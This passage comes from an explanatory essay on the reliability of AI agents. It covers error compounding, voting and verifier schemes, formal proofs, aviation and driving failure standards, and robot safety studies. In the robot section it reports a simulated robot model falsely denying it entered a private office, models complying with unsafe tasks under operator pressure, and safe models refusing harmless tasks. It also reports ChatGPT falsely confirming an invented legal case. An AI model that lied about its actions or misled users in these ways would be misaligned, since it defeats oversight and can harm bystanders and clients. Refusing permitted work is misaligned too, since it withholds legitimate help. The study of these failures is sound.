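Few employers would accept a 50% success rate. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate the horizon at higher rates in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent faces the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. Its chance of success then falls like the remaining share of a radioactive substance. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is

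p = 2^(−t/h)

This is LeCun's compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h · log₂(1/p)

For an agent with a 50% horizon of one working week, or 40 hours, the model predicts:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 13 hours |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 6 hours |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 35 minutes |
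| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 3.5 minutes |

If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon after about six doublings, or 22 months. Under this assumption, reliability automatically follows ability after a delay.

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
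| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 77 seconds | 37 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 4.7 hours | 63 minutes |

Differences between tasks could explain this even if the risk of failure is constant within each task. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over all tasks would be 4.9 hours, and its 80% horizon would be 43 minutes, about a seventh as long. The agent would fail many of the difficult tasks even when they are short, but still complete most of the easy ones when they are long.

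This makes the 99% horizon very hard to estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the half-life model gives about 13 minutes, while extending METR's curve through the two measured horizons gives about 9 seconds. Neither estimate is very reliable. Measuring the true value would take many runs on tasks with almost no errors. If even 1% of the tasks were impossible or wrongly scored, an agent that made no mistakes would only just reach 99%. Nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks contained errors.

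### When in a run do agents fail?

The risk may also change as a run goes on. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple job of looking up numbers and keeping a running total over many steps. The models already had all the information and the plan, and only had to carry it out. Their accuracy per step fell as the run got longer, partly because they made more new mistakes when the earlier text contained their own mistakes. Larger models were still affected by their earlier mistakes, but models that reasoned before answering were not.

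If the risk of failure rose during a task, the agent would do well on short tasks, but its success rate would drop quickly as tasks got longer. Its 80% horizon would then be more than a third of its 50% horizon, whereas the half-life model predicts about a third. In METR's results, it is less than a third. If the risk does rise during METR's tasks, differences between the tasks must more than cancel out the effect. It is also possible that agents fail early in many runs, for instance by misreading the instructions, and usually succeed in the runs that survive the start.

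Researchers can't tell from success rates alone whether the risk of a fatal mistake rises as a run gets longer or is highest at the start. To find out, they would need to identify the first mistake that the agent never repaired in each failed run. If risk rises with length, starting afresh after every few steps should help. If most fatal mistakes come at the start, checking the agent's plan before it begins would help more.

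### Horizons at work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which many jobs don't. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's report on how coding agents affect its own research. Naam's comparisons imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the start of September 2026, he estimates a best 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks, more than a hundred times longer.

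Part of that gap comes from comparing different models. For the same models, Naam finds a 33-fold gap for OpenAI and a 41-fold gap for Google. He also estimated his METR figures from a general index of AI capability instead of using direct measurements.

Impossible tasks, which Naam discusses as a possible objection, could account for more of the gap. Suppose 15% of the requests that employees give an agent are impossible for anyone to complete, because the request is too vague or the idea doesn't work. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent would have to complete 94% of the feasible ones. Under the half-life model, that alone makes the 80% horizon almost four times shorter. If 20% of the requests were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was. An employer would still see the agent often fail at short tasks, but a better model would fix only some of those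 failures.

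## Can unreliable steps make a reliable whole?

Although small error rates add up over a long task, a system can be much more reliable than its parts if it repeats the work, compares the results and throws out the bad ones. In November 2025, researchers used this approach to have a small language model complete more than a million steps without a mistake.

### Three copies and a vote

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory for circuits in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. He treated error as "an essential part of the process" rather than an accident. According to Gács (1986), each component in von Neumann's model fails with some constant probability.

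The simplest remedy is to build three copies of a component and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about once in 3,400 uses. With five copies, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 uses.

The device that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails 1% of the time, the final output is wrong at least 1% of the time, no matter how many copies feed into it. Von Neumann's solution was to carry each signal on a bundle of wires and use the value that most of them carry. Extra stages along the way return stray wires to the majority value before errors build up. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) summarizes the result that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error toward zero.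 This works only if the components are fairly reliable to begin with.

Language-model agents have an advantage over von Neumann's circuits, because ordinary software can count the votes and almost never miscounts.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to write out every move. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. With ten, they typically made their first mistake within about 100 moves. The researchers took such failures as evidence of a deeper limit on how these models reason.

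Critics blamed the test. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, were very accurate when asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Their answers took under 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. The comment also argues that a long solution isn't necessarily difficult, since each move in this puzzle is trivial to choose. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) adds that some of the other puzzles in the original study had no solution.

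Another objection was that the models ran out of room to write their answers. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the mistakes came far too early for that. With eight disks, for example, models went wrong at around move 40, well within their context windows.

The models knew the procedure, since they could write programs for it, but their early mistakes show that they couldn't reliably carry it out by hand. A model that makes its first mistake around the hundredth move is getting roughly 99% of its moves right. Asking for the program works better when the only goal is to solve the puzzle, but many jobs consist of small judgments that no program can make, and for those jobs the error rate per step matters a great deal.

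### A million moves without a mistake

Five months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason before answering, and gave it no tools.

The researchers split the task into single moves and made separate calls to the model for each one. Every call contained the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. In the strategy, every other move shifts the smallest disk one peg clockwise, and the move in between is the only legal one that leaves that disk where it is. Since no call contained the full history of moves, the prompt stayed short, and the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew.

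For each move, the software collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Roughly one in 1,000 answers of up to about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in ten longer answers.

The system got every move right.

### Why a small lead is enough

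The voting rule is easiest to analyze when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the model gives the right one with probability p and the wrong one with probability 1 − p, and voting stops when one answer leads by k votes.

If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes, and the probability of that exact sequence is p^(w+k) · (1−p)^w. Now swap every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins instead, and the probability is (1−p)^(w+k) · p^w. Dividing the first probability by the second gives (p/(1−p))^k, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has a mirror image, so these are also the overall odds that the right answer wins. Converting the odds to a probability gives

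P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

A task of s steps then succeeds with this probability raised to the power s. For a model that is right 99% of the time:

| Required lead k | Chance that a step goes wrong | All 1,048,575 steps right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | almost 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | almost 0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
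| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

If a model's answers are 99% accurate, increasing the required lead from three votes to four takes a third more votes and raises the success rate from 34% to 99%. Each additional vote of lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. Meyerson and colleagues could use a lead of three because their model was more than 99% accurate. With one error in 1,000 answers, the formula gives a success rate of 99.9% for that lead.

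Voting works this well only if the steps are small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely right, and it would take a very long time to get two answers that agreed.

### Errors that voting confirms

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that the votes are independent. Suppose a model gets 99% of the steps right every time and the other 1% wrong every time. Its accuracy is still 99%, but voting doesn't help, because every vote on that 1% is wrong. Voting does harm when the wrong answer is more common than the right one. If p is 0.4, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the chance of success from 40% to about 16%.

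Errors that recur like this are common and account for most of GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam*. Combining different models helps if their mistakes differ, but models from different companies sometimes fail on the same question, as they did on that exam.

Shared errors also occurred in the million-step run. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. When Meyerson and colleagues accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, both votes were wrong far more often, so discarding such answers mattered more than the average error rate suggests.

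Even with this precaution, step 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so it took the bottom disk for the top one and put disk 13 on it. Two of these answers contained the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, so the software counted them as different answers and split the votes for that move. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples, but the lead would have been smaller if the model had made its mistake more consistently.

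Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that the same phrasing doesn't trigger the same mistake each time. This wouldn't help with a question the model misunderstands however it's worded.

### Tasks that resist splitting or repeating

The researchers also gave the model the strategy, so it didn't have to find the steps itself. For many tasks, finding the steps is most of the work. For example, nobody could have listed the steps of the Riemann proof in advance.

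Counting votes also requires answers that match. Two correct disk moves are identical, but two good replies to a customer usually differ in wording. Another model could judge whether the replies mean the same thing, but it would add its own errors.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents decide by vote how to split multiplication problems. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of the products of two six-digit numbers. The result is encouraging, but multiplication is unusually easy to split.

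Actions that can't be repeated are harder to protect from error, because voting reduces errors in the decision but not in the action that follows. An agent can work out a hundred times which account should receive a payment, but it can send the money only once. A robot can use voting to choose where to grip a glass, and the glass may still slip.

### Checking instead of voting

Voting finds the right answer only if it is the most common one. A verifier, which checks an output independently of the model that produced it, can pick out a right answer that came up once in a hundred attempts and reject a wrong one that came up every time.

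| Verifier | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | A calculation | Wrong numbers entered |
| Software tests | Behavior on chosen inputs | Every other input |
| Proof checker | Each step of a formal proof | A theorem that isn't what people meant |
| Human review | Anything a person can judge | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |

A verifier needs to be very reliable if the model is usually wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and a verifier accepts every right answer and rejects 99% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, the same verifier accepts 9,000 right answers and only 10 wrong ones.

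Proof checkers come closest to the ideal. As Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction*, it hardly matters if a model writes nonsense proofs, because the checker rejects them and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so a false proof is very unlikely to get past it.

Having another model review the work is a weaker check, since that model may miss the same errors. Engineers working on formal proofs for parts of the Monad blockchain found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed, as they report in *finding bugs that frontier models miss*.

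Tests are easy to run, but they need some sign that an output is wrong. A crash is easy to detect, but an online shop that applies a discount twice keeps running, and a test catches the mistake only if someone has specified the right price. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs like this one, which break the implicit rules a program should follow, rarely trigger failures that automated tools can detect.

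### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for failures. It can show that a bug exists, but not that there are none. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published a project, covering 123 open-source libraries, in which Claude turned existing fuzz tests into proofs (Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

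Each fuzz test already contains a small program that passes an input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem compiled these programs for RISC-V, a type of processor. They then stated a theorem that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean, and Rocq's checker verified every step.

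The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and produced guarantees for 239 test programs. Claude couldn't prove the property for some of the programs it tried. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

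### What the proofs leave unproved

A proof of this kind doesn't show that a library does its job. *Pre-QED* (2026) explains that nobody wrote a separate specification, so the fuzz test defines what counts as correct. Some tests are strict and check, for instance, that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original. But if a test checks only for crashes, a library could return the wrong output for every input and still pass. The proofs also don't cover functions that the test never calls.

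They also depend on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that run several threads at once, load other libraries while running, or run on faulty hardware. It doesn't automatically carry over to the same library compiled for another kind of processor.

The models that proofs rest on can be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using Claude Code to help prove properties of xv6, a small operating system. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the model of the RISC-V processor that the proofs relied on. Testing therefore remains useful after a proof. *Keel* (2026) reports that a program already proved sound ran on about 64 million altered inputs without crashing, in a test of whether it behaved on a real computer as the proof assumed.

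A specification can differ from the software it describes. According to OpenNET, Anthropic also had Claude write an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and prove that it matched a formal description of the standard version. On 1.7 million random programs, Claude's interpreter and the standard one gave the same result 99.95% of the time. The differences, on roughly 850 programs, were known edge cases that the proof alone would not have revealed.

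Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He also doubts that all software has a single definition of correctness. An engineer can state what a database must do, for example, but there is no formula for a good user interface.

### What checking costs

Formal proof used to take too much work for most software. Anthropic gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. Now that models can write proofs, deciding what to prove takes the most work, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*. In the xv6 project, people didn't have to read the proofs, but their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the resulting paper.

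Automated checking can save people a great deal of work in mathematics. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to check. In 2026, Claude wrote a version in 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days (Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). Lean checks the proof, so people can trust the result without reading those lines, but they still have to confirm that the theorem stated at the top is Fermat's.

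When a person does the checking, the savings can disappear. If an agent succeeds with probability q and the reviewer recognizes every right answer, the average cost of an accepted result is

(cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / q

Suppose a job takes a person 30 minutes, and an agent that costs almost nothing gets it right half the time. If each check takes 5 minutes, the person spends 10 minutes on average per accepted result and saves 20. If each check takes 20 minutes, they spend 40 minutes on average and would have been faster doing the job themselves. Reviewers also miss errors, so even a quick check is no use if it lets through more errors than a person doing the job would make.

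The only thorough way to check a legal opinion or a business plan may be to redo much of the work. Using an unreliable agent can therefore be a worthwhile way to produce reliable work when checking the work takes less effort and is more reliable than doing it.

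## What do settings with no room for error demand?

No real system has an error rate of zero, so even "zero-error" work has to tolerate some failures, and regulators in some industries specify how many. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that in aviation, the tolerated probability of a failure falls as its consequences get worse. For aircraft that take off vertically, such as air taxis, the European regulator EASA accepts a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours and, in the strictest category, a catastrophic failure once in a billion flight hours.

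Regulators call a failure that rare "extremely improbable". According to the training company Sassofia (2024), this means that nobody expects it to happen during the operating life of all aircraft of one type. Large airliners have the same one-in-a-billion limit, which regulators derived from past accident rates. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each failure once per billion hours.

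People don't come close to this standard when they drive. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths on American roads per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death in about three million hours, roughly 300 times the rate that aviation standards allow for one catastrophic failure. The comparison is a little unfair, because the road figure covers every cause of death and the aviation figure covers a single fault. But it shows that a machine could be far safer than people and still fail a strict absolute standard, so it matters whether a job's error limit is a fixed number or is set relative to whoever does the job now.

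### The rule of three

Suppose an agent with an unknown failure rate p has completed n tasks without a failure. The probability of such a run is (1 − p)^n, if the tasks are independent. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

An agent with a higher failure rate than this would have failed at least once more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Turned around, it gives the number of trials that a requirement calls for:

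| Requirement | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 failure in 100 tasks | 300 tasks |
| 1 failure in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 tasks |
| 1.09 deaths in 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| 1 catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

In 2016, the research organization RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. In the RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

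To be likely to pass such a test, an agent has to be much better than the job requires. If a job tolerates one failure in 10,000 tasks, an agent that fails once in 20,000 is twice as good as it needs to be, yet it would get through 30,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to fail less than once in about 585,000 tasks. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,400 trials to support the same claim.

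Engineers calculate the probability of rare aircraft failures rather than flying a new aircraft for three billion hours before certifying it. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, covers how to calculate an average probability per flight hour and how to justify the assumptions and data behind it. For example, if two separate pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and no single event can disable both, they will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers can measure one pump's failure rate in a reasonable time and use it to calculate how often both will fail together.

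This method can work for the system around a language model but not inside the model, because a network has no separate parts with known failure rates to combine. For example, if a mechanical stop prevents a robot arm from reaching a stove, the chance that the arm touches the stove depends on the stop, and engineers know how to calculate that chance.

### When the model changes

The rule of three also assumes that the tested system is the one people will use. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that RAND's calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Language-model agents rarely stay the same for long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At five minutes per trial, one robot running nonstop would need 104 days to complete 30,000 trials, so it couldn't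 have finished testing the first model before the second came out.

A new model usually makes fewer mistakes overall, but it can make mistakes that the old one didn't, so strictly speaking its count of failure-free trials starts again at zero. The old results are still some evidence, especially after a small update. How much depends on how similar the two models are in the situations that matter, and nobody has a good way to measure that similarity when failures occur once in 10,000 trials. Changing the harness can have the same effect as changing the model. GPT-6 Astra's robot scores varied almost fourfold with the same weights.

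An operator could keep using an old version after testing it, as companies do with certified equipment, but would miss the improvements in newer models, including fixes for known faults. Someone who needs strong evidence of a low failure rate may therefore have to use a model well behind the best available.

### Driverless cars after 271 million miles

Driverless taxis are the physical system that has gone furthest in showing a low failure rate in public. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes its crash rates next to an estimate for human drivers:

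| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. They were in about 180 crashes with any injury, so this isn't literally zero error.

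Waymo's crash data come from reports that federal rules require, which cover any contact that causes damage or injury, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, the company uses police records and mileage from the same counties. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, it also raises the human rate for crashes that cause any injury. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. But Waymo's cars may also look safer than they are, because the company counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and it can't always get the report in time.

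The method has been peer-reviewed, and other researchers can repeat the calculation with public data. But the comparison is with average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Newer cars don't explain the difference. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 90% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers in recent models.

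The improvement also varies by type of crash. At intersections, human drivers would have had 404 crashes with injuries, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88, and these crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can be hit from behind however well its computer drives, so some of the remaining crashes may be outside the system's control.

Waymo hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it doesn't publish a separate comparison for them. Its mileage has almost reached RAND's 275 million, but at the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance.

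The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo argues that this is normal in vehicle safety research and that it tests every new version before release. The problem is shrinking as Waymo drives more miles. Quartz (2026) gives its mileage up to March as just over 220 million, so it drove about 50 million miles in the next three months. Human drivers would have had about ten crashes with serious injuries over that distance, which is enough to detect a large difference between Waymo and human drivers within a single quarter.

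### What Waymo's cars have that a language model lacks

Waymo has made the job easier in several ways. Analysts cited by Quartz point out that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. None of the five areas gets much snow. The cars have laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, so they can measure distances directly, whereas language models controlling robots often misjudge them. When a car encounters something unusual, it can contact a person, who gives it information about the scene. Waymo says this remote help is part of what allows it to expand safely.

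The driving system is also specialized. It uses neural networks, but engineers build, train and test it for driving. It has to react in a fraction of a second, while a general language model answering without reasoning took 2.5 to 5 seconds per decision in mid-2026. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 110 to 220 feet in that time.

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a machine that learns from data can be reliable in the physical world, but weak evidence about general models in kitchens, because driving is a single task with clear rules and easily counted failures. Waymo also had to work on that task for many years before it had enough miles to compare its rate of serious injuries with that of human drivers.

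### Safe in text, unsafe with a robot

Before letting a language model control a robot, a developer would want to know whether its safety training still works there. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models almost always responded safely and honestly to text descriptions of the situations, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often didn't understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

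Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that they designed the tests to bring out failures, so these are not the rates to expect in homes. The rate in practice is

(how often the situation comes up) × (how often the model fails in it)

If a robot gets the chance to hand a toddler a knife once in every 10,000 tasks and does so 30% of the time, it will hand over a knife three times in every 100,000 tasks. With a million robots at work, that rate would still be intolerable for this kind of mistake. The 30% comes from the test, but nobody has measured how often the chance arises.

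The two results also call for different remedies. A model that doesn't recognize a toddler in a camera image needs better perception. A false denial is worse in one respect, because an operator who relies on the robot's account won't learn that anything went wrong. The harness could solve that problem by recording the robot's position independently.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) looked for the cause of the gap between text and robots by changing one thing at a time. In each of eleven tasks, a request that sounded harmless would cause harm because of something in the scene. For example, the operator asks the robot to put anything that needs to stay cold in the fridge, but one item is a Salmonella culture and the fridge is for other supplies. The model faced each task in six forms, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. The information that revealed the danger was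 always available. If the model refused, the operator pressed it up to three times.

The average rate of unsafe actions across six models rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. Three open-weight models accounted for the whole increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The two GPT-6 models stayed at or below 10% in every form of the task, and Claude Fable 5.2 varied between 11% and 31% with no trend.

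So a model's behavior doesn't have to get worse when it controls a robot. The results suggest that the gap depends on the model and its training. They don't contradict those of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, who used other scenarios and older or smaller Claude models. In 73% of the unsafe runs in Alt's tests, the model pointed out the hazard before going ahead, so ignorance of the danger wasn't the main cause there either. Models also gave in to operator pressure about twice as often with a robot as in chat.

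Openly harmful requests may produce a similar gap. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares seven models' responses to five unsafe tasks in text, in a simulator and, for six of the models, on a real two-armed robot. According to Alt, models that refused in chat complied when controlling the robot.

Even the best of these results falls far short of demonstrating safety. Alt gave each model about 110 dangerous runs per form of the task. By the rule of three, a model with no unsafe actions in 110 independent runs could still act unsafely almost 3% of the time. A model could also get a perfect score by refusing everything, so Alt included harmless versions of each task, and the safest models sometimes refused those too.

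### Invented cases in court filings

Court filings leave little room for error, even though mistakes in them pose no physical danger. A lawyer can be fined for a single filing that cites a nonexistent case, and language models can invent cases that look real. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and received a false confirmation. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were fake.

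The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. By the end of 2025 it contained several hundred, so the problem didn't end with the publicity around the first case. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented citations courts missed. More use of AI would increase the count even if models were getting more accurate.

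The tolerance is hard to meet through accuracy alone. Suppose a model invents one citation in 1,000. A brief with 30 citations then has about a 3% chance of containing a fake one, and a lawyer who files 50 such briefs a year should expect one or two of them to contain a fake citation. But checking whether a case exists takes a minute or less, and software can do it automatically. A firm that checks every citation can therefore use a model with a much higher error rate than one in 1,000. Checking whether a real case supports the point it is cited for is harder, because someone has to read the case.

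Most of these lawyers could have avoided a fine by checking the model's output against a legal database. Because they didn't, the model's errors became false statements to a court.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

The lawyer can simply delete a fake citation before filing the brief, but the filing is hard to take back. Many jobs similarly involve a long stretch of work that anyone can revise and a few permanent actions. An agent can rewrite a message as often as necessary before sending it, and it can restore a deleted file as long as it hasn't deleted the backup.

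Only actions that can't be undone need an extremely low failure rate. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and five of them can't be undone, a person can approve those five in a few minutes. The other 995 can go wrong fairly often, as long as someone notices and repairs the errors in time. The harness, rather than the agent, should determine which actions need approval, because an agent that misunderstands an action may also misjudge whether it can be undone. For example, the harness could hold every payment above a certain amount.

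Robots make this separation harder because a much larger share of their actions is permanent. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFEHARNESS* that a plan can be revised freely, but a movement can't be recalled once it has begun. They tested GPT-6 Astra on 32 simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to avoid touching an obstacle, such as a wine bottle. The prompt told the model not to touch the obstacle, and the model mentioned the obstacle in its reasoning, but with ordinary tools the arm avoided it in only about 34% of attempts.

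The researchers then had software outside the model check each planned route before the arm moved, and choose where to grip an object so that the gripper stayed clear of the obstacle. Without any change to the model, the arm avoided the obstacle in 91.9% of attempts, and the share of completed tasks rose from 50% to 81.2%. The arm still hit the obstacle in about one attempt in twelve, partly because the software checked the route against an approximate measurement of the scene, and that rate is far too high for a room with people in it.

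Many robots can also be made safer by limiting the damage a mistake can do. A weak, slow arm that can't reach the knives doesn't need a failure rate of one in a billion. Stopping is often safe too, as long as the robot isn't holding something hot or blocking someone's way. But a car in traffic has to be heavy and fast to do its job, and stopping in the road can cause a crash. Waymo's figures include such crashes. When a child runs into the street, there is no time to ask a remote assistant, so the driving system has to meet the tolerated failure rate by itself.

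## Which limits shrink with scale, and why?

A failure rate generally falls with scale when developers can get many examples of the task, can tell good attempts from bad ones, and are training the part of the system that causes the failures. If any of these is missing, extra compute may do little to reduce it. Waymo needed many years to reach its low crash rate, while language models took about three years to go from failing at four-digit multiplication to getting twenty-digit products right.

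It is easy to miss that a limit is giving way, because a score can stay near zero while the model behind it improves.

### Steady gains that look sudden

Suppose a task has 50 steps, an agent passes only if it gets every step right, and each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before:

| Model | Errors per step | Steps right, on average | Passes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16% | 42 | 0.02% |
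| Second | 8% | 46 | 1.5% |
| Third | 4% | 48 | 13% |
| Fourth | 2% | 49 | 36% |
| Fifth | 1% | 49.5 | 61% |

Someone who gave the first two models ten attempts each would most likely see no successes and might conclude that the task was out of reach. Two models later, the agent passes more than a third of the time, although the improvement per step was steady throughout.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected many jumps of this kind, including some in GPT-3's arithmetic. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from how answers were scored. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for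 nearly correct answers, its arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than nine in ten of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so the jump in pass rate is real for anyone who needs the sum. But the smooth curve is more useful for forecasting, because it shows progress while the pass rate is close to zero. The forum post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* applies this to work that is hard to check, where ability may build unnoticed and then seem to appear suddenly.

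*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, another forum post, objects that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A small rise in score could reflect a huge gain in ability or a tiny one. If so, the smooth curve is no truer a picture of progress than the jumpy one. This is a problem for claims about how fast AI in general is improving, but less so for a limit on a particular job, where the pass rate is what matters.

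Some jumps in performance remain even with partial credit, because some problems depend on a single idea. A model that lacks the idea may get no closer to a solution by improving at everything else.

### Predicting a score before training the model

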